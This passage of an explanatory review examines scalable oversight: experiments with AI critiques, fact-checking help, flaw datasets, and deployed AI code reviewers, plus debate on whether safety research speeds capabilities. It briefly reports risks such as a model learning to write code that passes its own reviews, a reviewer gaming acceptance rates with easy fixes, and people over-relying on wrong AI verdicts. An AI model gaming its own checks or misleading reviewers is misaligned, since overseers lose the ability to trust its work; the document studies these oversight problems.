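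Accuracy rose at each level. In mathematics it went from 66.3% for a single answer to 82.5% for a critique and 90.6% for a critique of critiques. But the person who critiques the critiques builds on the work of four others, and five people working separately could also do better than one by voting. The researchers therefore compared methods that take about the same total effort. Five people can give five answers, or two answers and three critiques, or two answers, two critiques and one critique of the critiques.

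| Test | One answer (%) | Vote of five answers (%) | Vote of three critiques (%) | Critique of critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

With equal effort, a critique of critiques scored 0 to 4 points higher than a vote of ordinary critiques. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the largest gain was two or three questions. The evidence for ordinary critiques is stronger, because a vote of critiques beat a vote of answers by about 5 points on three of the five tests. Critiquing critiques was also faster than answering in some subjects. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques,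 but in mathematics it rose slightly.

A second experiment used answers and critiques from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The questions were harder, and the participants did worse on them than the models. The experiment allows a direct comparison of people judging a model's answers with and without its critiques, and shows how the model did when given the same two answers and two critiques.

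| Test and model | Person answers alone (%) | Person sees two model answers (%) | Person also sees two model critiques (%) | Model sees the same answers and critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

People with critiques beat the model in three of the four cases, but most of their improvement came from seeing the model's answers. If each test had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, adding the critiques changed the number of correct judgments by +2, +1, +5 and −2. Adding a further level of model critiques lowered people's accuracy in three of the four cases. This is weak evidence that critiques helped people, and even weaker evidence for going beyond critiques of critiques.

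The choice of questions may also have favoured people. Wen and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a person choosing between two of its answers had a good chance of seeing a correct one. A developer with no answer key could not select questions this way.

Models were worse at this task. When shown one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters did so 42.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that models would need special training to be good critics.

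### Feedback on 20,000 peer reviews

In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, ran a randomized trial of LLM feedback on its peer reviews, which are themselves critiques of scientific papers. The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

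For each paper, the researchers randomly chose whether none, half or all of its reviews would be eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system that made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One of the five calls acted as a critic and removed superficial or nitpicking comments from the feedback. When one reviewer asked "How is the performance on Llama?", the system replied that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

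Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 12,222 of the system's 69,836 suggestions, according to a count by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average. It also made authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' replies slightly longer.

In a blind comparison, two AI researchers preferred the revised version of a review to the original in 89 of 100 cases. But these cases came from reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the effect on a typical review. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, not a significant difference.

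The trial was much larger and more realistic than most studies of AI help, but it could not measure whether reviewers judged papers more accurately, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. The design also limited the system's effect on judgment. Thakkar and colleagues told it not to suggest new criticisms, and it rarely corrected misunderstandings because it could do so only by quoting a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. It mostly helped reviewers explain criticisms they already had.

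### Help that misleads fact-checkers

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a task with clearer right answers. Participants judged whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences had reference labels from high-quality human raters. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had no special training in fact-checking.

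The AI assistant split a sentence into its claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether each claim held up and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that gave that verdict as the confidence score. They then tested different kinds of help on 280 sentences with confidence scores of 62% or lower. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these. Of ten groups averaging about 72 people, one worked alone and the other nine each had a different kind of help.

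| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
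| Verdict and confidence | Better | Significantly worse |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence score, even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. The reasoning greatly improved their judgments when it was right but worsened them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. For example, a 15-point gain on the 60% of sentences the assistant got right would be cancelled by a loss of about 22 points on the rest.

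Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They give raters evidence to check and let them draw their own conclusions. A critique is closer to the assistant's reasoning and verdict, because it argues that something is wrong. CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs can mislead reviewers in the same way, but a programmer can often check a claimed bug by running the code. The study also used the sentences that were hardest for the assistant, and a critic that is usually right should mislead people less often.

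The two opposing arguments resembled a one-turn debate. They did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help, possibly because raters ignored them. The text was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered the odds of a correct rating to about 73% of what they were without help (a coefficient of −0.317 in the statistical model, and $e^{-0.317} \approx 0.73$).

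### Whether a person still adds accuracy

The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and even a majority vote of unassisted people reached only 80.6%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and asked people about the rest. The gain from this division of labour is

$$\text{gain} = s \times (h - a)$$

where $s$ is the share of cases sent to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those cases. People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%, with 71.3% accuracy against the assistant's 60.5%. That gives 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which raised the total to 89.3%. In another round, where raters had search results and evidence, their majority vote reached 84.5% on the same sentences, and the total rose to 91.3%.

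Part of that last gain probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. When more experienced people worked without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used for evaluation, which tends to inflate the measured gain. Having people judge every sentence, even with the assistant's help, was worse than using the assistant alone. Similarly, in the earlier CriticGPT study, people working with the critic did not clearly improve on the critic's own reviews.

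In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues repeated the approach on a wider range of tasks with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific first answered the questions without help. The table compares their majority vote with the model's most common answer on the test questions.

| Task | People (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
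|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 61.1 | 80.6 |
| BIG-Bench (mixed tasks) | 29.7 | 61.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 44.3 | 68.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting sabotage) | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Web of Lies (detecting deception) | 73.3 | 81.7 |
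| All 952 questions | 49.9 | 68.9 |

People did better only on Hidden Agenda, by one question out of 60. Combining people and the model raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether the gain was real. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing between their answers could add at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

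Detecting deception seemed to offer the best opportunity, since people and the model tended to make different mistakes there. On Hidden Agenda, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the model noticed technical threats. But on these tasks the model's confidence did not indicate which of its answers were wrong, so the researchers could not tell which cases to send to people.

They also tested help on the questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. As in the fact-checking study,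 people gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions and seldom by catching the model's mistakes.

In another condition, the model divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long passages and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but lowered it by 41.7 points on advanced science. Each group had few questions. The method did not improve the detection of deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

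People therefore improved fact-checking by a small but measurable amount, on the roughly one sentence in seven where the AI was unsure. On the wider set of tasks, the evidence is too weak to show any gain. Neither study tested a trained critic, and the participants were not experts. Experts might help more in advanced science, where most of the participants lacked the necessary knowledge, but a model stronger than GPT-5-mini would leave them fewer mistakes to correct.

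### Long answers with known errors

In all of these accuracy figures, a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets the same credit as one who finds the actual mistake. OpenAI had partly solved this problem by planting flaws, but only for summaries and short programs, and it did not release the CriticGPT data. In March 2025, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues published *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of longer, harder answers with experts' notes on what was wrong with them.

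The table describes the collections and how many samples the researchers considered reliable in the later conference version.

| Dataset | Subject | Where the errors came from | Reliable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes, which clinicians explained | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced science | GPT-4 drafts, which experts often rewrote to make the errors subtler | 382 of 396 |
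| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 inserted them, and the researchers checked them | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Programming | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted, and mistakes in its arguments about the programs | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which experts marked sentence by sentence | 372 of 452 |

In the Python collection, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether each program worked. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. A test that counted only verdicts would have missed these problems. Researchers can use these data to check whether a critic, or a person using one, found the real error.

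Even experts found it hard to establish the right answers. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could search the internet, but individual clinicians agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. In 97 of the 319 cases, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those cases as unreliable.

The clinicians also saw GPT-4's answer, which may have influenced them. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 got about 80% wrong, but did not tell the clinicians this until they had finished the first 149. After the warning, the one clinician who worked on all the questions agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the official answer more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other clinicians' results did not change significantly. No group worked without GPT-4's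 answers, so the study can't show how much they misled the clinicians, but the results of the clinician who answered every question suggest that a warning about a model's record can reduce over-reliance.

Recchia and colleagues used the datasets to test models as critics, but did not test whether people judge the solutions better with a critic's help. In 2025 they reported that expert baselines still exceeded the best model on some tasks. The conference version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), added newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In its comparison of models with expert baselines, only the medical baseline measures how well a person did. For advanced science and TheoremQA, the baseline is how often o3, after seeing both the correct and the flawed solution, agreed with the solution's author about where the first error was.

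## 2025–2026: AI code reviewers in daily use

In most of these experiments, people judged answers that researchers had picked for them. Programmers now get AI critiques of their own work, often without asking for them. To change a project's shared code, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed edits and lets colleagues comment before anyone merges them. OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and other companies offer AI reviewers that also post comments on pull requests.

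### What OpenAI added to CriticGPT

OpenAI's reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, is part of Codex, the company's system for writing code. CriticGPT, which they called unsuitable for deployment, read one short program at a time. A real change may touch ten lines of a very large project, and whether those lines are wrong often depends on code elsewhere. For example, a programmer might edit a function to return nothing when it can't find a customer, instead of stopping with an error. The edit looks harmless until someone searches the repository and finds that the billing code uses the result without checking it.

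Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the edited lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This makes reviews fast but hides problems like the one in the billing code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. The model then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, presumably because it could test a suspicion before reporting it.

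They also trained a version of the model to review code, with an emphasis on precision. People then evaluated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given a standard prompt and only the edited lines, found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained model's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

### When a comment is worth making

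Trębacz and colleagues chose high precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage that a wrong comment does.

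To take invented figures, suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm costs another 10. If the comment has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected gain is 42 − 5 − 3 = 34 minutes. If the chance is only 10%, the result is 6 − 5 − 9, a loss of 8 minutes. The comment pays for itself when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

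which is 15/70, or about 21%, with these figures. For a flaw that would cost only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. Pointing out a typo that would cost 5 minutes gains nothing even if the comment is certain to be right. For a flaw that would cost 100 hours, one chance in 400 is enough. The right level of caution therefore depends on the code, and teams can adjust it by putting instructions for the reviewer in their repository.

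The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the time needed to check a comment is hard to predict. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a Codex comment on her own old code was wrong, and learned that it was right only after an hour of investigation. If checking takes an hour, the comment with a 70% chance of being correct loses 21 minutes on average. In these cases, checking a reported flaw was hardly easier than finding one, even for an expert reading code she had written herself.

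Review comments are even harder to judge for people who didn't write the code. OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate the reviewer, and Trębacz said they still struggled to tell whether a comment was correct. Raters who judge a model's code are in the same position, since they didn't write it either. Trębacz and her colleagues therefore looked for evidence in real use, first in their own team, then across OpenAI, and then in a public release.

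### Why OpenAI keeps two verifiers

Trębacz and colleagues keep the automated checks that score a model's code during training separate from the reviewer they ship, because the two have opposite priorities. The training checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they report some that don't exist. Nobody reads these reports, so the rule for when to make one leaves out the time a person would spend checking it. If a false alarm is then as bad as losing one minute, a report is worth making at a 2% chance of being correct.

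Training checks can also use extra information about the task. If a function must reject negative numbers, a check that has this requirement can fail any program that accepts them. An AI reviewer that finds a function accepting negative numbers in a company's repository can't be sure whether this is a bug or the way the company records refunds. It has to work with incomplete specifications, and programmers lose trust in it if it insists on the wrong guess.

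Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model optimized too heavily against one verifier may learn to write code that is harder to review, with "overly cautious or stylised outputs". As with a biased critic in RLHF, the danger comes from a check that raises the same false alarm every time.

The separation is incomplete, because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. It could learn to write code that passes its own reviews, and Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly. The product may also supply training data. Trębacz said in her talk that real use offers "extra training signals for recursive reward modeling", but she presented this as an opportunity and didn't say whether OpenAI was using these signals. If OpenAI does use them, programmers' responses to comments could train the next critic, instead of the feedback from paid raters that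 CriticGPT learned from.

### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and every one inside the company. When it left a comment, the author changed the code in 52.7% of cases. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures show that people use the reviewer and often act on its comments, but not how often it is right. An author may accept a harmless suggestion because it's easy, and Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex often helps make the change. An author in a hurry may also ignore a correct comment. Positive reactions come only from people who chose to react, and the number of pull requests indicates how many reviews ran, not how many people read them. None of the figures counts bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also reports fewer merged changes that needed a later bug fix, but the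 post gives no number or comparison group.

The comparison between human and AI authors is also hard to interpret. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The gap may mean that its comments on Codex's code are less accurate, or that people put less effort into fixing a change they didn't write. More importantly, a bug that Codex misses both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment, so it can't affect either percentage.

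Trębacz and colleagues tested whether reviewing code takes less computation than writing it. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation a new reviewer could use to look for them. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. This supports the old assumption that finding a flaw is easier than producing a good answer, at least when models do both. But as the budget shrank, the reviewer's recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The test also included only problems that a reviewer had already found, so it couldn't reveal a shared blind spot.

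### What programmers do with the comments

Independent researchers have found similar acceptance rates. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers had left on 341 open-source Python projects. Project members had marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from the coding tool Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's, although anyone on the project can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code.

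The order of the three reviewers doesn't show which is best, because they comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and from Cursor concerned functional defects (missing or faulty behaviour), compared with only 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's covered a wider range, with about a fifth suggesting a different approach and another fifth concerning documentation.

Most of the unresolved comments met with silence. People replied to only 1,056 of 15,652, or about 7%. The researchers read 470 of these exchanges to see why the comments had stayed open:

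- In 114 cases, the programmer had accepted the comment and simply not marked it as resolved.
- In 112, the programmer explained that the code was that way on purpose.
- In 67, the comment was wrong. One reply in the study pointed out that the check the AI had asked for was already there, four lines further up.

The second group shows why Trębacz and colleagues worry about a reviewer that assumes it knows what the author intended. Reading the whole repository doesn't help if nobody wrote the intention down.

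The strongest predictor of acceptance was whether a comment included an edit that the programmer could apply directly. Long and complicated comments were accepted less often. Acceptance rates therefore partly measure convenience, and training a reviewer to raise them might lead it to suggest small, easy fixes at the expense of difficult but important objections.

### One company that tried to double its output

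*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from before and after AI review arrived at an unnamed mid-sized software company, which allows a comparison of human review in the two periods. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

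Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
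| An AI review | about 19 | about 84 |
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50 | about 50 |

Human work declined less than the shares suggest. If the shares start from the same baseline as the volume, then for every 100 early pull requests there were later 310, and the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

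When a person approves code without comment, the records don't show whether they read it carefully and found nothing wrong or just saw a clean AI review and clicked the button. Trębacz said in late 2025 that people at OpenAI were already beginning to rely on the reviewer to verify code, although she didn't yet consider the problem prominent. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which an assistant's wrong verdicts swayed people, is a reason to take the problem seriously.

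Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mostly for safer changes.

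The study also cannot show that AI review caused the decline in human review. The volume of code was growing at the same time, and without the AI reviews the company might have merged the extra changes unreviewed or left them waiting. The company's experience is probably not typical, because it paid for AI tools without limits and had many new repositories, where the gains in output were concentrated.

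Evidence from public GitHub projects is similar. *Who Finishes the Job?*, a 2026 study of follow-up fixes, cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests by AI agents have no record of human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that people who do get involved are often steering the agent rather than reviewing the code independently. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

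### Who approves the code in late 2026

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from a large multinational software company. People who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation, and the busiest teams may have adopted AI review first, which would hide a benefit. Respondents found AI review more useful when their organisation gave reviewing more resources, made authors do more of the checking before submission, and directed reviewers' attention to what mattered most.

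Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. The survey also found that review capacity was the main bottleneck, but its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in that finding.

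OpenAI's December 2025 post called its reviewer a support tool and no replacement for careful judgment, but the company has since gone further. *Harness engineering*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes how one of its teams has Codex review its own changes, ask other agents for more reviews, and keep revising until all of them approve. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". In September Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex and a co-author of the December post, said on a podcast that OpenAI's review models were already superhuman, according to a Chinese report by 龙玥, *Codex主管Tibo*. The report gives no measurements to support this claim. Sottiaux also said that OpenAI runs an AI security scan on every pull request and automatically blocks any that it flags.

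Anthropic released its code reviewer in March 2026. The company said the tool wouldn't approve changes, since "that's still a human call", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Launches AI-Powered Code Review To Enhance Pull Request Quality*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The second figure is a poor estimate of the error rate if Anthropic's engineers respond like the open-source programmers, who didn't reply to about 93% of the comments they left unresolved.

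On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Ship, which can approve code changes. One agent reviews the code, a second repairs the problems the first reports, and a third decides whether to approve the result under a policy the team has written (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). With the right settings, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). In that case, another program reads the critique. This is close to the Self-Refine loop, except that the output goes straight into working software.

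Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team undid about 20% more changes than before. Claude's review was only one layer of the team's process, so these results can't be attributed to it alone. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, and advises most customers to begin in a mode where the approving agent only records what it would have decided.

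Sottiaux expects machines to take over the checks for correctness and security, and thinks people should discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making. Murphy-Hill found reviewers already moving towards design and intent, a shift that AI both enabled and complicated. The open-source programmers disagreed with their AI reviewers most often about intent.

Riskier changes need more human review at Anthropic. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) reports that changes to written instructions may need no human approval once automated checks pass, while ordinary product changes may need one reviewer and the riskiest may need two. Other teams that want a person to sign off have to require it separately, because GitHub can count an AI reviewer's approval towards the number a change needs, according to Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review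 loop*.

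## Did this safety research make models more capable?

McAleese and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight from work that makes models more capable, but they described the ultimate goal of scalable oversight as training "better and safer policies", meaning the models being trained. People who judge answers more accurately produce better training data, which usually leads to a more capable model. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI therefore argue that this kind of safety work mainly speeds up the development of more capable AI.

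### Trading time for safety progress

Critics first made this charge against RLHF. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "capabilities externalities", or side effects on general AI progress, among the method's faults. Reinforcement learning already makes language models more capable than pre-training alone, and developers could push it much further.

OpenAI's alignment plan raises the same worry, because its last step was to have AI systems do alignment research. Leike acknowledged in a March 2022 post, quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, that a system much like the one he wanted could plausibly speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most of the time that goes into empirical alignment research resembles time spent on machine-learning research in general, so AI might already be automating the whole field by the time it contributed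 much to alignment. In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike said that one group of tasks for an automated alignment researcher looks like ordinary engineering to make models more capable.

Researchers sometimes defend such work as worthwhile if it produces, say, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. *A note about differential technological development* rejects this reasoning with an invented example. Suppose that aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them. The other 100 fall into four separate pieces, which can be done at the same time but take 25 years each because every step depends on the one before. The job then takes at least 25 years, however many people join. A project that brings powerful AI forward by a year leaves one year less for the slow pieces, and extra work on the rest can't make up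 for it.

The example shows why a favourable ratio isn't enough, but its numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows how much alignment work has to happen in sequence. It also leaves out the possibility Leike was counting on, that automated researchers could work through a long chain of steps much faster than people. The conclusion depends, too, on how much time a project takes away, since losing a few days out of 25 years would hardly matter, but losing several years would. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post that also opposes speeding up AI for the sake of alignment, discusses the objection that safety researchers are unlikely to give AI companies much real progress. Two people involved in the dispute have tried to estimate how much they contribute.

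### How much time RLHF cost

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he had led at OpenAI, including the 2017 robot and Atari experiments. He made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. This fits his other estimate that the work had brought powerful AI a few days closer, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time because imitating good answers worked nearly as well.

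Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it had a free chat interface and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

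Habryka's and Christiano's assumptions turned out to be closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an additional $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano then estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI and would bring in more competitors. Neither estimate is based on measurement, and both cover the whole release of ChatGPT, of which RLHF was one part.

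Soon afterwards, in February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became known for hostile replies. Another commenter, Gwern, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the episode can't settle whether RLHF made the difference.

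Christiano also argued that a delay could do harm. If safety researchers avoided making models more useful, people would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would come later but more abruptly. Similarly, he argued that if companies slowed the growth of their training runs now, growth would be faster later, from a lower level of spending. He thought it better for the training run that produces a transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. His critics can accept this and still want the extra weeks, because the benefit of a delay is hard to compare with the harm of more abrupt progress.

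None of these estimates covers critics, whose effect was probably much smaller. OpenAI didn't train a model on the judgments its raters made with a critic's help in either of its critic studies, so no published result shows that helping raters made a model more capable. The measured gains came from critics that produced scores directly, most of which learned from answer keys, automatic tests or expert grades.

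### Whether safety tests measure ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used data to examine whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and reading, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models, and it served as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they compared the order of the models on that score with their order on each safety test. They used Spearman's correlation, which, when there are no ties, is

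$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come out in the same order on both measures except that the top two swap places, the sum of the squared differences is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
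| QuALITY | Reading long passages | 88.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of chat answers, with a model as judge | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 62.1 |
| Sycophancy test | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |

For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. Many studies of scalable oversight use QuALITY and GPQA, and both behaved like ordinary tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that the methods built around them "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

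The correlations show only that more capable models answer these questions better when working alone, which researchers should expect from hard questions with known answers. An oversight experiment needs such questions so that researchers can check the judge. It measures how help affects the judge's performance while the model giving the answers stays the same.

Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but they accept that it may isolate calibration in comparisons of different techniques on a single model. By the same reasoning, GPQA can isolate the effect of a critic if the answering model and the judges stay the same. The 2022 experiment with planted flaws met this condition, because raters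 with and without help judged the same summaries.

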